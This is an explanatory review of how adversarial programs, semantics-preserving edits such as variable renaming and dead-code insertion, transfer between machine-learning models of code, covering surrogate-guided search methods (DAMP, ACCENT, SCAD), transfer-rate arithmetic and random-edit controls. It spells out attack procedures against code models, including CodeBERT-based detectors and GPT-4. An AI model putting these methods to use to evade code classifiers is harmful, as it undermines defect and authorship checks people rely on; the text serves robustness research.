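# Transferability of adversarial programs between code models

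## What it means for an adversarial program to transfer

An adversarial program is source code that someone has edited so that it still computes the same thing, but a machine-learning model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. Such models take code as input for tasks like suggesting a function's name, flagging likely defects, guessing who wrote a file or finding code that matches a search query. An adversarial program transfers when the editor finds it by working against one model and it also fools a second model that played no part in the search. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who can rely on it does not need access to the system under attack. It also bears on whether code models that different groups trained separately depend on the same features of a program.

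Take this short Python function, invented for the purpose, and an equally invented model that reads the body and has to suggest a better name than `f`:

```python
def f(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
    return total
```

The model answers `sum`, which is right. Now rename one variable:

```python
def f(values):
    largest = 0
    for v in values:
        largest = largest + v
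    return largest
```

Python attaches no meaning to the name of a local variable, so the new function returns exactly what the old one did. The model now answers `max`. A second edit leaves the names alone and adds a branch that never runs:

```python
def f(values):
    total = 0
    if False:
        values.sort()
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
    return total
```

The condition is always false, so the sort never runs and the caller's list keeps its order, but the model answers `sort`. The definition of an adversarial program requires the model to answer correctly before the edit. If the model had also answered `sort` for the original program, the edit would not have caused the error.

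Both changes are semantics-preserving, meaning that the program behaves as it did before. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers, use the same pair, renamed variables and dead code, to illustrate adversarial changes to code. Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, use six kinds of insertion: a branch under `if False`, a loop under `while False`, an unused variable, a function that nothing calls, a comment, and a statement that prints an empty string. Strictly speaking, the last one changes the output, since in Python it writes a blank line. Renaming also has to be done carefully to preserve behavior. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, change every occurrence of a name together and never let two different names become the same one. Even then, renaming the parameter `values` would be riskier than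 renaming `total`, because any caller who writes `f(values=...)` would get an error.

### Surrogate, target and access

The surrogate is the model that the attacker has and uses to search for adversarial programs. The target is the model that the attacker then tries those programs on. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" and the target the "victim".

Attackers differ in how much they know about the target. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, sort the published attacks on code models by this knowledge, and the levels that matter for transfer are these:

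| What the attacker has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The target's full weights | Searching on the target itself, with gradients; no surrogate is necessary |
| Queries to the target | Submitting edited programs and keeping those that shift the answer |
| Training data for the target's task | Training a surrogate to do the same task |
| Only a public encoder | Searching for edits that disturb the encoder's output, without knowing the task |

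The first level is usually called "white box". At the second level, the attacker queries the target, and the attack is easier when the target returns a confidence score with each answer than when it returns only a label. At the third level, the attacker may have the target's exact training dataset or only data of the same kind.

Many code classifiers consist of an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers (a vector), and a small classifier that assigns a label based on the vector. Research groups train encoders, such as the well-known CodeBERT, on large collections of code and publish them, and other people add a classifier for their own task. At the last level, the attacker knows which encoder the target uses and can download it, but has neither the classifier nor its training data and may not even know what the labels are. Li and Tang designed their attack for this situation,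 which they describe as the more realistic one.

In practice, an attack can combine these levels of access to the target. An attacker may use queries to build a good surrogate and then search on the surrogate alone, or search on a surrogate first and then use a few queries to choose the best of several candidates. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, separate "black box with probing" from "black box without probing" for this reason. Only the second is pure transfer, because the success rate of an attack that queries the target depends partly on those queries.

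### The substitute-model procedure

An attack by transfer has three steps.

1. The attacker obtains a stand-in for the target, either by downloading a published model or by training one on suitable data.
2. The attacker searches on the stand-in for an edit that makes it err.
3. The attacker submits the finished program to the target.

Researchers first showed that adversarial inputs crafted on one model often fool another model trained separately. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this finding in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* to attack a remotely hosted model that they could only query for labels. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) then extended the procedure to other kinds of model in *Transferability in Machine Learning*.

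Most of the work happens in the second step. A code model first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a vector. Suppose the attacker wants to replace a token *s*, with vector *e(s)*, by some other token *t*. The surrogate's loss *L* is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct answer, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient of *L* at *e(s)*. The replacement then changes the loss by roughly

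(*e(t)* − *e(s)*) · ∇*L*

The attacker computes this product for every permitted *t*, picks the token with the largest value, makes the replacement throughout the program and checks whether the surrogate now makes a mistake. If it does not, the attacker repeats the calculation from the new program. A name usually occurs in several places, so Wang and colleagues add up the gradients over all of them before choosing a token. Attackers can also try many edits without using gradients, since running their own copy of a model costs little and nobody else sees it.

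A surrogate can be much less accurate than its target and still produce adversarial examples that transfer. Papernot and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that the company MetaMind hosted and that returned only labels. They used the target to label 150 images of digits, trained a small network on those labels, generated new images in the directions where the network's output changed fastest, and used the target to label those too. After six rounds, their network classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, far below the target's 94.97%, yet the target misclassified 84.24% of the images they crafted on it. A second surrogate, which they started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67% accuracy, and the target misclassified 78.72% of the images crafted on that one. The attacker needs a surrogate that goes wrong in the same places as the target, and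 overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

### Counting transfer

Write *x* for an original program, *y* for the correct answer, *x′* for the version that the search on the surrogate produced, and *T* for the target. The transfer rate is a conditional probability:

P( *T(x′)* ≠ *y* | *T(x)* = *y* )

In words, it is the share of the programs the target first got right that it gets wrong after the surrogate-guided edit. The same quantity for any model and any attack is called the attack success rate, and Li and Tang define theirs this way. The condition after the bar has a large effect on the rate, as a count shows.

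Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker takes 1,000 programs, edits each by searching on a surrogate, and submits all 1,000 to a target. The target gets 800 of the originals right. For 400 of those 800, the search succeeds on the surrogate, meaning that the surrogate gets the original right and the edited version wrong. For the other 400, the search fails, and the attacker submits the best attempt anyway.

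| Invented example | Programs | Target errs after surrogate-guided edit | Target errs after random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right at first, search fools surrogate | 400 | 200 | 120 |
| Target right at first, search fails on surrogate | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Target wrong at first | 200 | left out | left out |

The same models, edits and errors give different rates depending on which inputs are counted. The surrogate-guided edits cause 240 new errors, which is 24% of all 1,000 inputs and 30% of the 800 inputs that the target first got right. The 30% figure is the transfer rate as defined above. Of the 400 that also fooled the surrogate, 200 fool the target, a rate of 50%.

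Each figure is useful for a different purpose. The 24% automatically falls when the target model is weak, because a model cannot newly fail on a program it already got wrong. The 50% counts only programs where the surrogate was right on *x* and wrong on *x′*, and it comes closest to measuring whether two models share a weakness. A patient attacker can also approach this rate in practice by submitting only the programs that worked on the surrogate. The 30% applies to an attacker who submits every program.

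A worse method is to count every error the target makes on edited programs, including old errors. If the 200 programs stay wrong, this gives 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. The MetaMind experiment used roughly this method, which did little harm because the digit classifier was about 95% accurate to begin with. The harm could be large for code, since the three defect detectors that Li and Tang attacked were between 44% and 59% accurate on unedited programs.

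Published work uses several of these conventions. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most popular measure is a "fooling rate" Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fooled the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fooled the target. The 50% figure is of this kind, although the formula does not require the target to have got the original right. The formal count in *Transferability in Machine Learning* ignores the correct answer and includes any input on which the second model's output changes, so a move from one wrong label to another would count.

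*Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on programs edited to fool a small function-naming model. The test started from 1,000 programs that the small model named correctly. GPT-4 named 67% of the originals correctly, and the attack succeeded on 21.04% of those, which is about 141 programs, or 14% of the full thousand. The edits fooled the small model on only 44.76% of the 1,000 programs, so more than half of the edited programs were never adversarial for it. The reported success rate includes both groups, so a Q/P figure from the same experiment could be noticeably different.

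### The random-edit control

A target model may err on an edited program simply because the program now looks odd. If so, the surrogate contributed nothing, and random edits would have worked as well. To test this, the experimenter applies the same number and kinds of edits to the same programs, but chooses the names and positions at random.

In the invented example, random edits make the target err on 160 of the 800 programs it first got right, or 20%. The transfer rate was 30%, so using the surrogate added 10 percentage points to the error rate from random edits alone.

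The control has to use the same denominator as the rate it accompanies. The 400 programs on which the search succeeded are probably the fragile ones, and random edits also do better on them, working on 120, or 30%. The surrogate's advantage on these programs is therefore 20 points, not the 30 points found by comparing the 50% rate on them with the 20% rate for random edits on all 800 programs. On the other 400 programs, guided and random edits do equally well.

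The random baseline also has to match the guided attack in effort. If the experimenter makes ten random versions of each program and counts a success whenever any of them fools the target, the result is a crude query-based attack, not a baseline for a single submission. For renaming, the random names should come from the same pool as the guided ones, since a model may react quite differently to `qzxv` than to `largest`.

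Li and Tang ran such a control on code, comparing their attack with a version that combined its insertions at random. On a defect-detection task in C, the guided attack succeeded on 40.64% of the programs that a detector built on the CodeT5 model had classified correctly, and the random version on 19.25%. For a detector built on CodeBERT, the rates were 10.46% and 3.35%. Averaged over three models, the random version's success rate was about half that of the guided attack on defect detection and about two thirds on identifying a program's author. These results are for one model at a time, so they measure what guidance adds, not transfer between unrelated models, but they give an idea of how much of an attack's success random insertions can produce.

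When edits guided by a surrogate model work better than random edits on a target model that the search never used, the two models must share some sensitivity. They may both be sensitive to the same words, or to the same non-robust features, which are patterns that help prediction on ordinary data but that permitted edits can destroy or reverse.

### Any error or one chosen error

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. (The "target" of a targeted attack is that answer, not the target model.) Suppose the attacker renames `total` to `largest` because this makes the surrogate wrongly answer `max`, and the target model, given the same program, wrongly answers `count`. The attack has transferred as an untargeted attack, but not as a targeted attack aimed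 at `max`.

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the probability of some error is the sum of the probabilities of all the particular errors and so can never be smaller than any one of them. In the invented example, the target newly erred on 240 of 800 programs. If it answered `max` on 60 of those, the rate for that answer would be 7.5%, against 30% for errors of any kind.

Two models that both solve a task must roughly agree on which inputs deserve the correct label, but they need not agree on which wrong label to give an input they misclassify. The clearest evidence comes from images. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 photographs that five image classifiers all labelled correctly and crafted altered versions on each classifier in turn. With their optimization method, every untargeted example fooled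 the model it was crafted on, and between 61% and 95% fooled any given one of the other four. Targeted examples made with existing methods "almost never transfer with their target labels". The researchers also found that the five models' gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions while their decision boundaries lined up well, which would fit models that share the edge of the correct region and little beyond it. When they searched against several surrogates at once, a large proportion of the targeted examples transferred with their target labels.

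For code, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the task. A defect detector has only two answers, so its only possible error on a defective function is to call it clean, and the two kinds of attack are the same. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model chose from a list of 500 function names, so it had 499 possible wrong answers and the two kinds of attack differ. Wang and colleagues attack code search by trying to push an irrelevant snippet up the results for a particular query, which is closer to a targeted attack.

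### Why code differs from images

Much of the theory of transfer, and most of the early experiments, concern images, where an attacker can adjust each pixel by any amount. The standard quick attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel one small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

The result looks identical to the original, but its thousands of tiny changes together have a large effect on the model.

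An attacker on images can make thousands of invisible changes, but an attacker on code can make only a few large, visible ones. There is no token halfway between `total` and `largest`. The gradient gives a direction in the space of token vectors, and the attacker has to pick the existing token that lies closest to that direction. This replacement is a large step, and the estimate (*e(t)* − *e(s)*) · ∇*L* is accurate only for small ones, so the search has to run the surrogate again after each replacement to measure its actual effect. Much of the program also can't be changed. Keywords, operators and the names of library functions must stay, and as Chen and colleagues point out, even a small change to code can make a program fail.

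Experimenters can use the rules of a programming language to show that an edited program still computes the same thing, and run tests to catch editing mistakes, whereas people have to judge whether an altered photograph still shows a stop sign.

Tokenization creates a further difficulty that arises only in transfer. Each code model has its own vocabulary and its own way of splitting text into tokens. One model might split the name `total_count` into `total`, `_` and `count`, and another into `total` and `_count`. The search picks tokens from the surrogate's vocabulary, but the attacker submits text, which the target splits in its own way. A name that is a single token with an extreme vector in the surrogate may become three tokens with ordinary vectors in the target. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because they all take a grid of pixels, though the size of the grid may differ.

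Wang and colleagues found this mismatch between two code-search embedding models. CodeT5+ usually treats an underscore as a separate token, while OASIS usually attaches it to the start of the next one. The renamed programs still transferred between the two models, probably because the attack's search also favours replacement tokens that resemble words in the query. Familiar words probably keep their effect better than arbitrary strings when tokenizers split them differently. Without this preference, the attack weakened about twice as much on Nomic-embed-code, a much larger model not used in the search, as on the surrogate.

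## The first tests on code, with graph networks and authorship classifiers

In 2019 two research groups published attacks on code models, and each also ran a small experiment on transfer. A group at the Technion attacked neural networks that fill in missing variables in C# code and found no significant evidence that its adversarial programs transferred between networks. A group at the Technical University of Braunschweig attacked classifiers that guess who wrote a C++ program, and most of the programs that fooled its surrogate model also fooled the target.

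### DAMP and its direct success

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) presented the Technion attack, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. Later work on code search uses it as a baseline. DAMP makes a single change to a program, either renaming a variable or declaring an unused one, and the main task in both cases is choosing the name.

Write the variable's current name as a vector *v* with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. Let *J*(*c*, *b*) be the model's loss on the program *c* when the wrong answer *b* counts as correct, so that a low loss means the model is close to answering *b*. DAMP holds the model's weights fixed and computes

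*v′* = *v* − η · ∇*J*(*c*, *b*)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to *v* and η is a step size. The result has a number for every name in the vocabulary, and DAMP picks the name with the largest. This ranks names in the same way as the product (*e(t)* − *e(s)*) · ∇*L* in the previous section, with the sign reversed because the attacker wants to move toward one answer. An untargeted attack instead adds the gradient of the loss for the correct answer. DAMP repeats the step from each new name and stops at the first success.

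One of the paper's examples is a Java method that sorts an array by swapping neighbouring elements. The model code2vec predicts the name `sort` for it with a probability of 98.54%. Yefet and colleagues chose `contains` as the wrong name they wanted it to predict. DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, and code2vec then predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. When they chose `escape`, DAMP left the existing code unchanged and declared an unused integer called `upperhexdigits`, and code2vec predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%.

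The DAMP attack was tested on three models and two tasks. Code2vec represents a Java method as a set of paths through its syntax tree (the tree of its grammatical parts) and chooses a name for the method from about 200,000. GGNN and GNN-FiLM are graph neural networks, which represent a program as linked nodes and pass numerical messages along the links for several rounds. They fill a blank in C# code by choosing among two to five variables of a suitable type, so code with a wrong choice still compiles but contains a real bug. On this task, DAMP renames an unrelated variable, never the correct one or the wrong one that is the target of the attack.

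The rates below cover only programs that the model got right before the attack. The random baseline had as many tries as DAMP. It used random names from the vocabulary when attacking code2vec and random characters when attacking the graph networks.

| Model | Edit and goal | DAMP | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Rename, any error | 94.00% | 65.90% |
| code2vec | Unused declaration, any error | 78.17% | 45.10% |
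| GGNN | Rename, any error | 42.01% | 3.76% |
| GGNN | Rename, chosen error | 31.00% | 2.16% |
| GNN-FiLM | Rename, any error | 16.45% | 4.44% |
| GNN-FiLM | Rename, chosen error | 12.38% | 3.81% |

Yefet and colleagues randomly chose ten method names and tried to make code2vec predict each one by renaming a single variable. The success rate ranged from 17.20% for `clear` to 89.61% for `mergeFrom`.

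A much simpler method did better than DAMP on four of these ten goals. It uses the variable name most exclusively associated with the wanted answer in the training data, without computing any gradient. For the goal `run`, it succeeded 59.08% of the time, against 48.48% for DAMP. Any model trained on the same data could learn the same association, which might let the attack transfer.

### No sign of transfer between graph networks

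Yefet and colleagues discuss transfer in one paragraph and report no transfer rates. They "did not find significant evidence" that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same dataset, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN. They conclude that transfer in discrete domains such as code remains an open question.

With a few exceptions, they also found no transfer from one program to another on the same model. In one of these exceptions, declaring an unused integer called `introsorter` changed code2vec's prediction to `sort`, with a probability of 100%, both for a method it had named `reverseArray` and for one it had named `indexOf`. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so the word probably occurs in the training data almost only inside sorting code.

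Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target model or a similar one. They argue that an attacker could train a surrogate on the target's answers, and they cite work on machine translation that did this. Their negative result shows that sharing a task and a training set was not enough for attacks to transfer between GNN-FiLM and GGNN. It does not contradict their argument, since nobody had trained GNN-FiLM to imitate GGNN.

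They do not explain the result, and the explanations that follow are interpretation.

The renamed variables may have been too closely fitted to one network. Both graph networks build a name's vector from its characters, so DAMP can use any string as a name. In one example it renamed `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and GGNN then chose the wrong variable in a different method. Such a string is meaningless to a programmer and probably absent from the training data. It works because of how one network's character filters respond to it, and a separately trained network has different filters. The renamed variable is also not one of the candidates, so its effect has to reach the blank through rounds of message passing. The two networks compute their messages differently and run for different numbers of rounds (six in GGNN, ten in GNN-FiLM).

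DAMP stops at the first success, which probably also reduces transfer. Another model can easily still be right about a program that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary.

GNN-FiLM was also a poor surrogate because it was hard to fool. DAMP would fool it on about 165 of every 1,000 programs it got right. If a third of those also fooled GGNN, the transfer rate would be 33% over the 165 programs but only 5.5% over all 1,000, which is not far above the 3.76% that random names cause. Yefet and colleagues don't say which total they divided by.

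Another possible reason is that the attacks were targeted, since targeted examples transfer badly between image classifiers. This would be a good explanation for code2vec, which has 200,000 possible answers, but it is weaker for filling a blank with at most five candidates. On GGNN, requiring one specific error lowered DAMP's direct success only from 42.01% to 31.00%.

The paper does not test whether edits like `introsorter`, which draw on associations in the data, transfer between two method-naming models. Such a test might have shown transfer.

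Li and Tang misreport this result in their 2025 summary of earlier work, where they credit Yefet and colleagues with having "identified cross-model transferable perturbations for code naming tasks". The only pair of models that Yefet and colleagues name in their transfer paragraph was choosing variables, and the finding was negative. On the naming task, they showed an edit that worked on several programs, all on one model. Both findings appear under the heading "Transferability", which may explain the mix-up.

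### Imitating another programmer

An authorship classifier predicts who wrote a file from programmers' habits, such as preferring `while` to `for`. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) attacked two such classifiers in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, rebuilding both from other groups' published designs. One is a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that uses counts of words and syntax patterns. The other is a recurrent neural network that uses only words. The data were 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, each of whom had solved the same eight problems in the 2017 Google Code Jam contest. On unedited files from a problem held out of training, the random forest identified the right author 90.4% of the time and the recurrent network 88.4%.

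The attack chooses from 36 transformations, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, replacing C++ output commands with the older C function `printf`, changing data types and renaming variables. Gradients are no use against either classifier, because the attacker cannot compute a program from a point in the space of word counts. Quiring and colleagues therefore use Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree in which each branch is one transformation. The search tries random sequences of up to five transformations, submits the resulting programs to the classifier, and uses the scores to decide which branches to extend.

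With these queries, the attack made the random forest misattribute 99.2% of the files it had originally attributed correctly, and the recurrent network 99.1%. Making a classifier attribute a file to a chosen programmer was harder, and worked 77.3% of the time on the random forest and 81.3% on the recurrent network when the attacker had two sample files by that programmer to copy names and other details from.

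Every rewritten program still gave the correct output on the contest's test input, but one transformation does not always preserve a program's behavior. It replaces a C++ string with a fixed-size array, which a long enough input would overflow.

Quiring and colleagues also consider an attacker who cannot query the classifier, for example because somebody uses it in secret, but who can collect code by the same programmers from public repositories. To test this case, they split the training files into two separate sets with three files per author, then trained the target on one set and a surrogate on the other, using the random forest method for both. The search ran on the surrogate alone and aimed at one chosen author. To help transfer, they changed the search to continue after its first success, collect every version that fooled the surrogate, and submit only the highest-scoring one.

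Of the programs that fooled the surrogate, 79% also fooled the target. Over all attempts, the attack succeeded on the target 52% of the time. The search therefore fooled the surrogate on about 66% of attempts (0.52 / 0.79), assuming that no attempt that failed on the surrogate worked on the target. The success rate was 77.3% when the attacker could query the same kind of classifier, but the two experiments differ in more than access. The surrogate and target had only three training files per author, so they captured each programmer's style less precisely, which Quiring and colleagues give as a reason why the attack was harder.

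A transfer rate of 79% is high for a targeted attack, probably because the target is a real developer whose habits appear in both sets of training files. If a program is rewritten with that developer's loops, output commands and type names, any classifier that has learned their style should attribute it to them. Quiring and colleagues similarly take the result as a sign that the attack changes features that indicate the chosen developer "across models".

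The experiment is still an easy case for transfer, because the surrogate and target had the same features, learning method and 204 authors. Quiring and colleagues did not test whether adversarial programs made against the random forest also worked against the recurrent network. They also ran no control with random edits, although such edits would rarely make a classifier pick one chosen author out of 204.

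### SCAD and the question of shared features

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) tried to drop these assumptions in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers*. Their attack, SCAD (source code authorship disguise), trains a neural network as its surrogate. The network's input is a count of paths through the syntax tree, each linking a word in the program to the grammatical structure around it. For each of its 37 rewriting rules, SCAD finds which path counts would change and uses the surrogate's gradients to estimate how far those changes would move the prediction toward another author. It applies the best rule and repeats.

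The main experiment had six target models, each combining one of three kinds of feature (hand-designed style measures, word sequences or character sequences) with one of two learning methods (a random forest, or a recurrent network with a random forest on top). The surrogate and target each learned to identify 1,600 programmers, and Liu and colleagues varied the share of programmers common to both models from 10% to 100%. They report misclassification rates above 30% in every setting and above 60% when attribution to any wrong author counted as success.

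Yang and colleagues write in their survey that SCAD needs the surrogate and the target to use similar code features. The main experiment does not support this, since none of the six targets took syntax-tree paths as input. The claim may come from a separate experiment, in which Liu and colleagues gave the surrogate the target's own features and learning method to compare SCAD with the Braunschweig attack on equal terms. The target was the random forest over hand-designed features, the hardest of the six to fool. The results below are for 1,600 programmers.

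| Attack | What the attacker has | Any wrong author | Chosen author |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAD | Target's scores | 80.80% | 64.66% |
| SCAD | Surrogate of the same design | 65.35% | 44.14% |
| Quiring and colleagues | Target's scores | 75.34% | 55.10% |
| Quiring and colleagues | Surrogate of the same design | 62.40% | 40.99% |

Liu and colleagues also roughly reproduced the Braunschweig transfer result. They reran the attack with a surrogate on code from 204 programmers, and the classifier attributed the code to the chosen author 47.96% of the time, close to the original 52%.

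The survey and the SCAD paper also disagree about training data. Liu and colleagues write that misclassification rises as the surrogate and target share more programmers, while Yang and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing a peak at 90% overlap. The survey also says that Quiring and colleagues' surrogate had the target's exact training data, but the two shared only programmers, not files.

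A larger problem with reading SCAD's figures as transfer rates is that the attack queries the target. SCAD submits the rewritten program to the target, and if the target still predicts the right author, SCAD rewrites the program further and submits it again, until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The attacker needs only a label each time, which is much less information than the scores that Quiring and colleagues used. Because of these retries, SCAD's success rate is an upper limit on what the surrogate alone would achieve.

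Liu and colleagues ran a random-edit control on 100 programs. Randomly chosen rules caused a misclassification 12.64% of the time, and applying all the rules caused one 22.46% of the time. A commercial tool that scrambles names caused one 5.60% of the time. These rates are far below 60%, so the surrogate's guidance clearly helped. How much it helped is less clear, because the guided attack could try again after a failure and the random rewrites apparently could not.

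### What the early experiments compared

The graph-network and authorship experiments differ in both their models and their edits. GNN-FiLM and GGNN are different designs trained on the same data, while Quiring and colleagues' two random forests had the same design but used different files. DAMP changes one name. The authorship attacks usually change only a few lines, but in the untargeted attack, about half of the features changed for most of the files that fooled the random forest. It is easier to see why edits like these would carry over to another classifier that counts similar features.

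The authorship classifiers in these experiments also had no pretraining on large collections of code. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven pretrained code models to recognise authors, using code by 463 developers, and attacked them with the kind of rewrites that had fooled earlier classifiers. The rewrites succeeded 42.18% of the time on an older neural network without pretraining. All the pretrained models were harder to fool than that except Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly retrain for the task. They did not test transfer, but they found that different models identified authors by largely different features of style. A rewrite that hides the features one model uses may therefore leave another model's features intact, even when both were trained on the same files.

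## Five comment generators tested on each other's adversarial programs

A comment generator is a model that reads a function and writes a sentence describing what it does. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked five such models with a method called ACCENT, then tested the programs made against one model on the others. The authorship experiments had only tested transfer from a single surrogate to its targets, so this was an early full cross-test. On Java code, programs made against one generator cut another's score by more than half. The score of Rencos, the only one of the five that looks up similar code before writing a comment, hardly changed.

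### The models and the data

All five models pair an encoder with a decoder, which writes the comment one word at a time.

- The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the code token by token and updates a running state as it goes.
- The Transformer compares every token with every other. Ahmad, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *A Transformer-based Approach for Source Code Summarization*, adapted it to this task and let the decoder copy rare words, such as function and variable names, straight from the code.
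- The graph network works on the program's syntax tree.
- CSCG, the "dual model", learns to write comments for code and code for comments at the same time, so that each task constrains the other.
- Rencos, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Retrieval-based Neural Source Code Summarization*, adds a search of the training data to an LSTM generator.

None of the five models was pretrained on large collections of code. They were trained on two public datasets of functions with comments, one in Java and one in Python. In the version that Ahmad and colleagues used, the Java set has 69,708 methods for training and 8,714 for testing, and the Python set has 55,538 functions for training and 18,502 for testing.

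The score is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a generated sentence shares with a human-written one. For a Java method in the Transformer paper that evaluates a query on an XML document, the human comment is "evaluates the xpath expression as text", and the model wrote "evaluates the xpath expression as a text string". Ignoring the full stop, 6 of the model's 8 words appear in the human comment, as do 4 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, here about 54 out of 100, with a penalty for sentences that are too short. A good comment can therefore score 54, and an average in the forties is respectable. On the Java test set, the Transformer scored 44.58 and the dual model 42.39.

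### How ACCENT chooses names

ACCENT only renames identifiers, and the experiments allowed it two or three per program. It works in four steps.

1. For each identifier in the program, ACCENT collects candidate names that could replace it.
2. It submits the program with each candidate to the model under attack and measures how far the BLEU score falls. The candidate that causes the largest drop becomes the replacement for that identifier.
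3. It estimates the identifier's saliency, meaning how much the identifier matters to the program as a whole. This estimate comes from the encoder of a separately trained LSTM, not from the model under attack.
4. It ranks the identifiers by score drop and saliency together, and makes the substitutions from the top of the list until it reaches the limit.

The attacker needs the model's output and a correct comment to compare it with, but no gradients.

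In the third step, the same kind of LSTM encoder helps rank the identifiers whichever model is under attack, so programs made against the Transformer and those made against the graph network will often have the same identifiers renamed. Some of the transfer between the five models may come from this encoder. An attack that relied on the surrogate alone would better test what the models share.

### Reading one cell of the Java matrix

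Comments are not simply right or wrong, so Zhou and colleagues measure relative degradation instead of an attack success rate. If *B(x)* is a model's average BLEU on the original programs and *B(x′)* its average on the edited ones, the relative degradation is

(*B(x)* − *B(x′)*) / *B(x)*

The transfer matrix has a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. Cells on the diagonal give the results of direct attacks, and the rest give transfer results. With the LSTM as surrogate and the Transformer as target, the score falls from 44.58 to 19.10, a 57% drop.

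The table shows this cell alongside its two comparisons and the result for Rencos. The Transformer scores marked "about" were calculated from the percentages.

| Target | Edited programs | BLEU before | BLEU after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Random renaming | 44.58 | about 27 | 39% |
| Transformer | ACCENT on the LSTM | 44.58 | 19.10 | 57% |
| Transformer | ACCENT on the Transformer | 44.58 | about 13 | 70% |
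| Rencos | ACCENT on other models | 44.0 | about 43.4 | about 1% |

The Transformer lost 39% under random renaming, the control. Searching on the LSTM added 18 points to that, for a total of 57%, and searching on the Transformer itself added 31. By this measure, a little under 60% of the benefit of a guided search carried over from one model to the other. Without the control, the two models would appear to share more of their weaknesses, since the transferred programs do about four fifths as much damage as a direct attack.

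Any renaming removes a name that was probably helping the model, and the source of the new name matters little. A good surrogate can improve on this only by finding names that mislead the model.

The 39% figure for random edits has a serious weakness because only about 31% of the randomly edited programs compiled, and the rest did not preserve semantics. If the figure is an average over all the random edits, the loss on the valid ones could be quite different. Suppose the broken programs lost 45% on average. The valid ones would then have lost about 26%, and the LSTM's guidance would have added about 31 points to the loss. If the broken programs lost 35%, the valid ones would have lost about 48%, and the guidance would have added only about 9 points. A better control would discard programs that do not compile.

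Relative degradation also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across comments. A 57% loss could mean that every comment got somewhat worse, or that more than half became useless while the rest were unchanged. Because it doesn't measure the share of programs that transferred, it isn't directly comparable with the 79% from the authorship experiment.

Still, there was clearly transfer here, whereas the two graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attacked showed no significant transfer. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. DAMP never renamed one of the possible answers, but in comment generation the names in the code often supply words for the comment. A method whose variables are called `hosting_service` and `name` is likely to have a comment containing those words, and any model trained on such pairs of code and comments will learn to use the names.

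### Why Rencos hardly moved

Given a function to describe, Rencos first retrieves two similar functions from its training data. The search engine Lucene finds one by comparing syntax trees written out as sequences, and the other is the function whose encoder vector is closest. The decoder then works on all three functions at once. At each step it adds up three sets of probabilities for the next word:

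P(final) = P(input) + 3 · Sim₁ · P(retrieved₁) + 3 · Sim₂ · P(retrieved₂)

Sim is 1 − d/L, where d is the edit distance between the input and the retrieved function and L is the length of the longer one, so it is 1 for an exact copy. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor 3 because it worked best on their validation data.

The attacker edits the input function but not the retrieved ones. If ACCENT renames three variables that each occur three times in a 100-token function, 9 tokens change. If both searches still find an unedited copy of the function, Sim is 0.91 and the two retrieved functions have a combined weight of 5.46, against 1 for the edited input. About 85% of the total weight is then on code the attacker didn't edit. Even if the retrieved functions are only half similar to the input, their share is 75%.

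When ACCENT attacks Rencos directly, the score drop it measures includes the effect of retrieval, so its search can favour names that make Rencos retrieve the wrong functions. Programs made against the LSTM or the graph network disturb retrieval only by accident. The limit of two or three changed names also restricts the direct attack, because most of the input's text and nearly all of its syntax tree stay the same.

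Rencos's resistance to the attack is weak evidence that it understands code better, because its generator is an LSTM, a kind of model the attack fools easily, and its protection comes from comments written for other functions.

The Java data also favour Rencos. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the test set contains exact copies of other functions in the dataset. Removing these copies reduced the test set from 8,714 methods to 6,449. Rencos's designers had removed duplicates from their own test data, but Zhou and colleagues probably had not, because their Transformer score exactly matches the one Ahmad and colleagues reported for the full 8,714 methods.

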